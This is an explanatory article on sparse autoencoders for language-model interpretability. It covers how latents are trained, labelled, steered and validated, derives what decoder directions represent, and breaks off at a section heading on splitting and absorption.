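# Interpreting and validating sparse autoencoder features and their decoder directions

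## Sparse autoencoders, latents and the claims made about them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts a person can understand. It rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers label individual directions with short descriptions, such as "Arabic script" or "Golden Gate Bridge", and often use the same directions to change what the model writes. These descriptions can mean several different things, and many of the field's problems come from treating evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

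### Directions in the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as a direct path from input to output. Information flows only forward through the text, so in "The bar closes at 4" the vector at "bar" cannot reflect the later words that indicate which kind of bar is meant. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

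At an intermediate layer, the model's activation for each token is a single vector $x$ of $n$ numbers. The working assumption behind SAEs is that concepts correspond to directions in this $n$-dimensional space. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". In the version of this assumption in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each feature has its own direction, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

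Most features in a language model don't have a neuron to themselves, which makes the model harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other, so when one is active, the others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are rare, because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

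Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

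### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. It has two steps:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list of $M$ numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. Each of the $M$ units is a latent. Latent $i$ has an encoder direction $w_i$, which is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and a decoder direction $d_i$, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The dot product of $w_i$ with $x$, plus a bias, gives a number called the pre-activation, and the function $\sigma$ decides whether that number is enough for the latent to fire. (Some versions subtract the decoder bias from $x$ first.) Written out as a sum, the activation becomes

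$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the latent's activation and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error, the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reproduce. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary.

A latent is part of the autoencoder, whereas a feature is a property or concept in the language model that somebody claims the latent represents. Many papers use "feature" for both, so calling a latent a feature already implies that the claim is true.

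Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The squared distance rewards accurate reconstruction, $S$ penalises using many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. The main families of SAE differ in $\sigma$ and $S$:

- With ReLU, which Bricken and colleagues used, a latent fires whenever its pre-activation is above zero, and $S$ is the sum of all the activations (the L1 penalty).
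- With TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted, only the $k$ latents with the largest pre-activations fire on each token, so training can do without a sparsity penalty.
- With JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced, a latent fires when its pre-activation clears a positive threshold learned for that latent, and $S$ counts the latents that fire.

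The newer activation functions exist largely because the L1 penalty distorts activations. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example. Suppose the true activation has length 1 and lies exactly along one decoder direction, and the L1 coefficient is $\lambda = 1$. If the latent takes the value $f$, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f = 1/2$. Training therefore favors half the true value, even though $f = 1$ would reconstruct the activation perfectly. This bias is called shrinkage, and TopK and JumpReLU avoid it.

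Better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't guarantee cleaner concepts, though. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested SAEs trained on the small model GPT-2. They used pairs of sentences that share a word, such as astronauts walking in "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth, and checked whether the most active latent changed when the word's meaning did and stayed the same when it didn't. ReLU SAEs had the best combined score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK.

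Latent activations are never negative. ReLU and JumpReLU guarantee this, and Gao and colleagues add a ReLU after the TopK step to ensure it. A latent can therefore push the reconstruction along $d_i$ but never along $-d_i$, so if a model stores two features in exactly opposite directions, the autoencoder needs a separate latent for each.

The other convention is that decoder directions usually have length 1. Without this constraint, an SAE trained with an L1 penalty could halve every activation and double every decoder column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues fix the columns at unit length during training. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) lets the lengths vary, weights the penalty by them, and rescales them to 1 after training. In both cases, $d_i$ gives only a direction, and $f_i(x)$ is how far the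 latent moves the reconstruction along it.

Even very large dictionaries lose some of the information in a model's activations. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Outside researchers can now use ready-made dictionaries such as Google's Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million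 to 27 billion parameters. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses these dictionaries.

### How a latent gets its label

Training an SAE does not show what its latents mean. To interpret a latent, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the latent activates most strongly. A person or another language model reads those passages and writes a label. The researchers then steer the model with the latent once to see whether the output changes as the label suggests.

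The interventions involved are simple. Steering means adding a multiple of a decoder direction to the model's activations, or fixing the latent at a chosen value, and observing the output. Ablation means removing the latent's contribution and observing the output. If the experimenter leaves the reconstruction error in place, as Jørgensen and Hansen do, fixing latent $i$ at a value $\alpha$ replaces $x$ with

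$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

A large $\alpha$ gives strong steering, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ablation. On a token where the latent is inactive, ablation changes nothing but steering still moves the activation by $\alpha\,d_i$, so the two experiments test different things even though they use the same vector.

The workflow goes back to two reports from Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer model with 512 neurons and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents closely. They tested in four ways whether one latent represented Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. They also measured how reliably the latent fired when Arabic script was present, and found that it missed some, which other latents covered. When they ablated the latent, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. Finally,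 they pinned the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a prompt that counted from 1 to 10, and the continuations shifted towards Arabic script. They acknowledge that they chose latents that were easy to analyse.

Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a production model. For each latent they examined, they tried to show that the associated concept is reliably present when the latent fires and that intervening on the latent produces relevant behaviour. In their best-known demonstration, they fixed a Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation, and the model then generated replies describing itself as the bridge.

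The protocol that has since become routine is less thorough than either original. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, describe the standard protocol as labelling a latent from its top-activating texts and steering that one latent at a typical strength. They object that other strengths can change the label. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) calls the combination of filtering latents and validating them by steering well established. The routine protocol omits ablation on ordinary text, which provided substantive evidence in the Arabic-script case.

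### Detecting, contributing and controlling

Labelling a latent "Arabic script" can imply three separate claims. The detection claim is that the latent fires when the feature is present, and only then. The contribution claim is that removing the latent's activation changes the model's predictions on ordinary text where it fires. The control claim is that steering the model along the decoder direction produces the behaviour in the label across a range of prompts, without badly degrading the text.

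In a heated office, someone could label a wall thermometer, a shut window and an unplugged spare heater "warmth", each for a different reason. The thermometer detects warmth, but removing it wouldn't cool the room, and forcing its needle up wouldn't heat it. The shut window helps keep the room warm, since opening it would cool the room. But it is shut on mild days as well as cold ones, so it doesn't indicate the temperature, and shutting it further can't add heat. The spare heater would warm the room if switched on, but while unplugged it neither contributes to the current warmth nor indicates the temperature.

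Similarly, the text that activates a latent can differ from the text it produces when used for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a latent in an early layer of a Gemma 2 model that fires strongly on the word "primary". Steering with it at moderate strength had no useful effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school" over and over, as though the preceding word had been "primary". The direction therefore affects the output, but it doesn't make the model write about whatever is primary. A latent in a later layer showed the opposite pattern. Its decoder direction promotes "hair" and related tokens, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced fluent sentences about hair, yet none of the tokens that activated it most were hair words. It may well respond to contexts in which "hair" is a likely next word, which is a different feature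 from the one a reader would guess from the steered text.

A latent can contribute to a model's output without giving control over it, and copying is the clearest case. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, gave Gemma-2-2B strings of random words in which an earlier sequence repeats, so that the right answer is whatever word followed it the first time. A latent that supports copying will help the model predict "enlarged" in one prompt and an unrelated word in the next. They removed the same latent across many prompts and compared the changes in the logits. For copying and rule-following latents, the changes mostly had no shared direction to steer along. Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more consistent effects, but even these usually spread over several directions.

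The clearest example of latents that can steer a feature without detecting it comes from a toy network, where the true features are known. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found latents that never fired when their matching feature was present. Ablating these latents had exactly zero effect, but adding their decoder directions still steered the feature with high specificity. Toy results provide little evidence about how common this is in large models, but they do show that a latent whose decoder direction steers a feature does not necessarily detect that feature.

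Collecting more top-activating texts would not close these gaps. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves that two models can agree on every activation and output in the observed data and still respond differently to the same edit, even in opposite directions. The exception is an edit whose average can be built exactly from differences between activations already in the data. For any other edit, finding out how the model responds requires intervening on it.

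## What a decoder direction represents

Researchers usually label a latent based on the text that activates it, then steer or ablate with its decoder direction. Training ties the direction to the label only loosely. No term in the loss refers to concepts, so training adjusts the direction to reduce the squared error as much as possible, given when and how strongly the latent fires. What the direction represents can therefore differ a good deal from the concept in the label, even when the label describes the latent's firing perfectly.

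### The condition that training imposes

Take latent $j$ and subtract everything else that the SAE contributes to the reconstruction. What remains of the activation is the leftover

$$r_j(x) = x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \neq j} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

and the latent can cover it only with a multiple of $d_j$. Hold all the latent activations and the other directions fixed, and write $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over training tokens. The squared error is then

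$$\mathbb{E}\lVert r_j - f_j d_j \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert r_j\rVert^2 - 2\,d_j \cdot \mathbb{E}[f_j r_j] + \mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\lVert d_j\rVert^2$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $d_j$ to zero gives

$$d_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j\, r_j]}{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}$$

The decoder direction is an average of the leftovers, the parts of each token's activation that the other latents don't reconstruct, weighted by how strongly the latent fires. Tokens on which the latent doesn't fire contribute nothing. If two tokens have the same leftover, one on which the latent fires at 10 contributes ten times as much as one on which it fires at 1. The denominator affects only the vector's length.

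The encoder also changes during training, so the activations aren't fixed. But once training has converged, no small change to the decoder alone can lower the loss, so the condition must hold for the activations the trained encoder produces. Real training runs stop a little short of convergence, so the condition holds approximately.

Most SAEs also keep $d_j$ at length 1. The last term of the squared error is then a constant, and the best choice is the unit vector with the largest dot product with $\mathbb{E}[f_j r_j]$:

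$$d_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j\, r_j]}{\lVert \mathbb{E}[f_j\, r_j] \rVert}$$

Given the same leftovers, constraining the length of a decoder column doesn't change its direction, but it does change the reconstruction error. Without the constraint, the average of $f_j\,\varepsilon$ is zero, so the latent couldn't explain any more of the error by adjusting its decoder column. With the constraint, the error can still contain a multiple of $d_j$. For example, if shrinkage makes a latent fire at half its proper value, half of the feature stays in the error every time, because the decoder can't lengthen the column to compensate.

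### One latent, two concepts

Suppose a model represents two concepts by orthogonal unit vectors $a$ and $b$. Concept $b$ occurs only with $a$, on 60% of the inputs that contain $a$. For instance, $a$ might be a football match and $b$ a goal in that match. The SAE has one latent whose activation is 1 when $a$ is present and 0 otherwise, but no latent for $b$.

The leftover is $a + b$ on 60% of the inputs where the latent fires, and $a$ on the other 40%. The decoder direction is therefore

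$$d = 0.6\,(a+b) + 0.4\,a = a + 0.6\,b$$

Its cosine with $a$ is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.857$, an angle of about 31 degrees. Rescaled to unit length, it is $0.857a + 0.514b$.

Mixing in $b$ reduces reconstruction error. If the direction were exactly $a$, the SAE would miss $b$ on 60% of these inputs, for an average squared error of 0.6. With $a + 0.6b$, it falls short by $0.4b$ when $b$ is present and overshoots by $0.6b$ when $b$ is absent, which lowers the average squared error to 0.24. The latent still detects $a$ perfectly, so any test of when it fires would support the label "football match", but every use of its decoder direction would also add some of the goal-scoring direction $b$.

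The mixing gets worse if the encoder adapts. An encoder that also responds to $b$ fires more strongly when $b$ is present, so those inputs get more weight in the average and add more of $b$ to the decoder. If the encoder and decoder converge to the same direction, ignoring biases and any sparsity penalty, the coefficient of $b$ relative to $a$ rises from 0.6 to 0.72 and the decoder's cosine with $a$ falls to 0.81.

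A second latent that fired on $b$ and wrote $b$ would solve the problem, because the first latent would then always have exactly $a$ left to reconstruct. With a sparsity penalty, though, a second latent can instead cause absorption, where the general latent stops firing on the cases that the specific one covers. No extra latent helps if $b$ accompanies $a$ on every input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, a reconstruction objective cannot reliably separate features that always occur together.

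### Too few latents, or too few firing at once

The bias matters when $b$ can also occur without $a$. If the decoder bias is free to adjust and the latent fires at 1 exactly when $a$ is present, the amount of $b$ in the decoder direction equals the frequency of $b$ on inputs with $a$ minus its frequency on inputs without $a$. The direction therefore contains a positive amount of whatever is more common with $a$ than without it, and a negative amount of whatever is less common with $a$.

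Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained single-latent SAEs on exactly this kind of data, with two orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. Their results agree well with the formula:

| Relation of $b$ to $a$ | Frequency of $b$ with $a$ / without $a$ | Formula | What the trained SAE learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% / 20% | $a$ | $a$, with $0.2b$ in the decoder bias |
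| Only occurs with $a$ | 20% / 0% | $a + 0.2b$ | $b$ at about a quarter of the weight of $a$ |
| Positively correlated | 20% / 10% | $a + 0.1b$ | Some $b$ under a weak L1 penalty, none under a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 10% / 20% | $a - 0.1b$ | A negative amount of $b$ |

The value of one quarter in the second row is close to the 0.24 that results when the encoder adapts as well. A stronger sparsity penalty removes the mixing only in the positively correlated case, where adding $b$ to the encoder makes the latent fire on extra inputs. When $b$ occurs only with $a$, or when the amount of $b$ is negative, mixing causes no extra firing, so the penalty does not discourage it.

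They call this mixing feature hedging, and expect it to be the norm in language models, where nearly every feature correlates with some other and even very wide dictionaries miss features. To test for it, they added 64 new latents to trained SAEs and continued training, and compared the result with a copy given the same extra training without the new latents. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a missing feature, that part should shrink once a new latent represents the feature. On Gemma-2-2B, the old directions moved more along the new ones than along random directions at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536 latents. The effect was much larger at 4,096 latents and below.

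One experiment added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent came to fire on links to CSS files in HTML code. The existing latent whose decoder changed most along the new latent's direction was one for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly to link CSS files. The label "rel attribute" would have correctly described when that older latent fired, but before the new latent was added, its decoder direction also included some of the CSS component. The experiments stop at 65,536 latents and models of about 2 billion parameters, so they don't show how much mixing remains in dictionaries with millions of latents.

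An SAE with enough latents can still learn mixed directions if too few latents can fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0, the average number of latents active per token, has a correct value, and that directions mix when an SAE falls below it. Researchers have mostly treated L0 as a free choice that trades sparsity against reconstruction. The paper proves the result for two orthogonal features, $a$ and $b$, and an SAE that can fire only one latent per input. When both features are present, a latent pointing purely along $a$ misses $b$, so tilting it slightly towards $b$ reduces the error in proportion to the tilt. When $a$ is alone, the same tilt increases the error only in proportion to the square of the tilt. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the loss, so the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum.

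They then trained SAEs on toy data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to an L0 of 5 reached a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary under the same limit scored 4.88. A researcher who picked the one with the lower error would reject the correct dictionary. In a smaller experiment with five features, an SAE initialized at the correct directions still drifted away from them when its L0 was 1.8 and the true value was 2. Too high an L0 also produced mixed directions, but many latents stayed correct, whereas too low an L0 damaged all of them.

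The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true features or the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reasoned that decoder directions should overlap more if many of them contain pieces of the same features, so they measured the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. In toy data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of latents were also best at predicting labelled properties of text at roughly that L0. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 under 100. For one Gemma layer, the average changes little over a wide range of L0 around its minimum, so the measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge.

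### Filters and patterns

A latent has two directions, and there is a general reason why they should differ. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained it for brain recordings. Suppose one sensor measures a brain signal $s$ plus a disturbance $n$, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor measures the disturbance alone:

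$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

Subtracting the second sensor from the first recovers $s$. This is the dot product of the data with $(1, -1)$, a vector that Haufe and colleagues call a filter. The filter gives both sensors weights of equal size, although the second contains none of the signal. The vector $(1, 0)$, which they call the pattern, describes where the signal appears in the data. They warn against reading a classifier's weights as a map of the brain, because a surgeon who did so could cut in the wrong place.

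The same numbers describe two overlapping features in a language model. The direction of $s$ is $(1,0)$ and the direction of $n$ is $(1,1)$, at 45 degrees to each other. To detect $s$ without responding to $n$, an encoder direction has to be at right angles to $(1,1)$, and $(1,-1)$ is. To write $s$ into the activation, the decoder needs $(1,0)$. Swapping the two causes errors in both tasks. Taking the dot product of the activation with the decoder direction gives $s + n$, so the detector responds to the disturbance. Adding the encoder direction to the activation is no better, because

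$$(1,-1) = 2\,(1,0) - (1,1)$$

which amounts to adding two units of $s$ and removing one unit of $n$.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert filters to patterns by regressing the data on the extracted signals with least squares. In an SAE, the latent activations are the signals, and this regression is the optimality condition for all the decoder directions jointly. Training without a length constraint therefore makes the decoder a set of patterns by construction. Jørgensen and Hansen recommend treating decoder directions as the learned representations of features and not expecting encoder directions to be clean. The full encoder, including its bias and threshold, is the right tool for detecting a feature, while the decoder is the right tool for writing one into the model's activations.

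That rule can still give a vector that includes more than the concept, because a pattern includes everything that accompanies the signal and that no other latent accounts for. In the football example, the encoder could read $a$ alone while the decoder writes $a + 0.6b$, and adding the encoder direction would then be the cleaner intervention. Haufe and colleagues make the related point that a pattern is only as correct as the decomposition it comes from.

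The angle between a latent's encoder and decoder directions varies between SAEs. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) report that the two are closely aligned in the public SAEs for Gemma 2. They still treat each latent as a pair of directions, because the encoder direction carries information that the decoder direction can lack about what activates the latent. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B, described below, support this for the model's early layers.

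Oursland (2026) makes a more radical case for the encoder in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, which removes the decoder altogether. The model is a single linear layer with a ReLU. Its loss makes 64 units compete to account for each input, with penalties that stop units from going constant or duplicating each other. After training on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, the model's encoder weights looked like recognisable digits, while those of an ordinary SAE looked mostly like noise. A linear classifier on the decoder-free units correctly identified 93.4% of the digits, against 90.3% for the ordinary SAE and about 92% for raw pixels. Oursland argues that an ordinary encoder only has to produce activations that the decoder can use, so the readable structure ends up in the decoder.

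This shows that training can make encoder weights readable, but it doesn't justify interpreting the encoder of an SAE trained in the usual way. MNIST is also an easy case because the model had far fewer units than the images have pixels, so it didn't have to separate more features than dimensions. Oursland ran no interventions.

### Projecting a direction onto the vocabulary

One quick way to interpret a decoder direction needs no text at all. The model turns its final activation into logits by normalising it and multiplying by a matrix $W_U$, called the unembedding. Doing the same to a decoder direction gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

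$$\ell_j = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(d_j)$$

The highest-scoring tokens are those the direction would promote if nothing else in the model acted on it. Liu and Deng list "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among the top tokens for one latent in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B.

They measured how often this gives a coherent result, counting a latent as coherent if its top tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the latents in the two Gemma 2 models they studied were coherent. The exact share depends on thresholds they set by inspection, but the trend across layers held when they changed them. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no latents were coherent in the early layers, and more than half were in the last.

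The projection predicts real effects. Liu and Deng ablated coherent latents on the prompts that activated them most and measured the change in the logit of each latent's top token. They compared this with the effect of ablating an incoherent latent of matched size that fired at the same position. The coherent latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for coherent latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for incoherent ones. However, these prompts are the most favourable for finding an effect, and a change in one token's logit is evidence that a latent contributes to the output, not that it controls it.

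The projection doesn't capture what later layers do with the direction. In the early layers of Llama, decoder directions gave almost no coherent tokens, but many *encoder* directions did when Liu and Deng compared them with the model's input token embeddings. These latents detect particular input tokens, and their decoder directions pass that information to later layers. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, so a coherent list from an early Gemma layer may reflect the current input token rather than the predicted next token.

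Other decoder directions act on attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. A direction can change which earlier positions a token draws on, or how much later tokens draw on it, without promoting any recognisable word, so someone who looked only at its vocabulary projection could easily dismiss it as meaningless. Liu and Deng found such latents by multiplying decoder directions by the attention weights of the next layer. Across the models and layers they tested, ablating the latents that should change which earlier positions a token draws on altered that attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating matched controls.

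### Rescaling the activations

The squared error in an SAE's loss measures distance in activation space. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that this error assigns capacity by the size of a displacement and doesn't directly measure whether information can still be read from the reconstruction. Stretching one axis a hundredfold makes errors along it count ten thousand times as much. So changing the activations' units affects what an SAE learns, even when the change loses no information.

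Multiplying all activations by the same constant changes the balance between reconstruction and an L1 penalty. In the shrinkage example from the previous section, a feature of length 1 and a penalty coefficient of 1 gave an activation half the correct value. Multiplying the activations by 10 gives the feature a length of 10. With the same coefficient, the loss is then $(10 - f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f = 9.5$, so the shrinkage falls from 50% to 5%. This effect does not occur in a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty.

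Stretching some axes more than others does more damage, and the optimality condition helps locate the source. If every activation $x$ becomes $Tx$ for some invertible matrix $T$ and the latent activations stay the same, each unconstrained decoder direction $d_j$ becomes $T d_j$, and applying $T^{-1}$ gives back $d_j$. Any real change in what the SAE recovers must therefore come from the latents firing differently or from a constraint such as unit length.

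In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) tested how large this change can be. They generated data from 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, with two active in each sample, and stretched it unequally along different axes, as a model's final layer does when it computes logits. The most stretched axis grew 100 times as much as the least stretched. They scored recovery by matching learned directions to true ones and averaging the signed cosines. An SAE trained on the original data scored 0.836, and one trained on the stretched data scored 0.503. The score probably fell because stretching turns most directions towards the same few axes, making directions that were well spread out nearly parallel.

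Undoing the scaling does not always help. When Xiao and Wilson generated the well-spread directions in the output coordinates instead, training in those coordinates scored 0.836, and undoing the scaling lowered the score to 0.482. Training always worked best in the space where the true directions had been generated. In a separate experiment, they corrected the error measure but still gave the encoder stretched inputs. Recovery rose from 0.484 to 0.628, while undoing the scaling completely raised it to 0.818. This fits the algebra, since much of the damage came through the encoder's inputs.

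These recovery scores have no direct equivalent for a language model, because nobody knows in which coordinates its concepts are well spread. Xiao and Wilson measured reconstruction on three small language models, along with how well single latents detected labels such as a text's topic. Removing the scaling improved the reconstruction of the unscaled activations in all 18 settings but worsened the reconstruction of the logits in 17. It did not consistently improve label detection on the two models held out of development.

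Rescaling also changes the cosines that researchers use to compare directions. The direction $a + 0.6b$ has a cosine of 0.857 with $a$. If the axis of $b$ were ten times longer, the same latent would have the direction $a + 6b$ and a cosine of 0.16 with $a$, although it would fire on the same inputs and contribute the same information. A cosine between two directions is therefore meaningful only if the reader knows how the activations were normalised.

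### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts don't have the single true direction that this section has assumed so far. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Engels and colleagues, who grouped the decoder directions of SAEs and found that those for weekdays and for months form circles. It also describes a proposal by Olah and colleagues that a feature can be a curved surface, covered by many latents that respond to similar text and have directions at small angles to each other.

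A circle makes sense for weekdays, because Sunday is next to Monday. Idealised, it puts day $k$ at the point

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

in some plane of the activation space. The day is then an angle, and two numbers are necessary to specify it. Going from Monday to Tuesday and going from Thursday to Friday are movements in different directions, so no fixed vector means "one day later".

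Under the optimality condition, a latent that fires only on Monday has a direction that points to Monday's place on the circle. The direction of one that fires equally on Monday and Tuesday points to the midpoint between them, with a cosine of about 0.90 to each. A latent that fires equally on all seven days, provided they are equally common and no other latent covers them, gets the average of the whole circle. That average is zero in this plane, so the latent's decoder direction can contain only what all seven days share outside it. A researcher could correctly label this latent "days of the week" from its activating text, but its direction would carry no information about which day.

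Sun and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions such concepts occupy. They collected activations for months, weekdays and chemical elements from three small language models, clustered them, and estimated the number of dimensions along which each cluster varies. The averages ranged from about 2.6 to 3.8. These estimates are weaker evidence than the circles because the method first compresses the activations to 50 dimensions with an algorithm that can distort shapes. A word's activations also vary between sentences for many reasons besides the concept, so a cluster with three dimensions doesn't necessarily mean that the concept has three.

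These findings cover only a few ordered families of words, so they do not show how many of a model's concepts have this form. When a concept does have it, a single decoder direction can accurately describe one part, such as Monday, without describing the whole concept well. Training the SAE better would not change that if it kept the same kind of decoder, because each latent could still write along only one line.

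## Checking that a latent is the feature its label names

In the football example, the label described the latent's firing perfectly, but many labels don't. Researchers test the detection claim, that the latent fires on the labeled concept, by comparing its activations with the text. A label usually also implies that the language model itself represents the concept as a unit, so the latent shouldn't be an accident of one training run. To check this, researchers train another SAE with a different random seed, size or dataset and look for the same latent.

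### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a latent's firings on which the feature is present. Recall is the share of inputs containing the feature on which the latent fires, which is the same as the firing fraction if any activation above zero counts as firing:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{fires and feature present}}{\text{fires}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{fires and feature present}}{\text{feature present}}$$

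The 81% reported for the Arabic-script latent in the first section is its precision. Precision and recall both depend on the activation cut-off. Ignoring weak activations usually raises precision, and it can lower recall but never raise it.

Suppose a sample of 100,000 tokens contains 5,000 that begin with the letter L. A latent labelled "starts with L" fires on 1,000 tokens, and 950 of those begin with L. Its precision is 95%, but its recall is 950/5,000, or 19%.

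The 20 tokens that activate this latent most strongly would probably all begin with L, and a reader would accept the label. The list leaves out the other 4,050 L tokens because the latent doesn't fire on them. The list doesn't measure precision either. If the latent fired weakly on another 900 tokens that don't begin with L, its precision would fall to 50%, and the top 20 would be the same.

### How automated scoring works

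Dictionaries are too large for people to check, so a language model usually writes each label and a second model, the judge, tests it. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in 2023, the judge uses the label to predict the latent's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so later work mostly uses classification. In detection, the judge uses the label to pick out the texts that activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether the latent fires on them.

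*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version of detection. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from up to 15 top-activating sequences. A separate copy then classified 100 sequences, 50 that activated the latent at varying strengths and 50 random ones that didn't. The score was the copy's accuracy.

This kind of test would give the "starts with L" latent an excellent score. If each token is one example and the judge applies the label perfectly, the judge is correct on about 95% of the activating tokens. It is also correct on about 96% of the 99,000 silent tokens, since only 4,050 of them begin with L. The overall score is about 95%, even though the latent misses 81% of the tokens its label covers. The missed tokens hardly affect the score because random sampling seldom picks them.

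Sampling near misses fixes this. If all the examples on which the latent does not fire began with L, the judge would wrongly predict that it fires on all of them, and the score would drop to about 48%. Another kind of near miss, text that resembles the feature but lacks it, tests precision. The sentence pairs that Minegishi and colleagues used are a good example, since a latent labelled "outer space" should not fire on the space between someone's teeth. In GPT-2, the most active latent distinguished meanings more often in deeper layers, so a label that refers to a word's meaning needs this test most in early layers, where the latent may fire on the word regardless of its meaning.

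Weak activations need sampling too, because a latent can be specific at the top of its range and vague below it. A judge that sees only strong activations measures precision only for those. If a researcher intends to use the latent only above some threshold, it is fair to test it only there, provided that recall is calculated at the same threshold.

### Splitting and absorption

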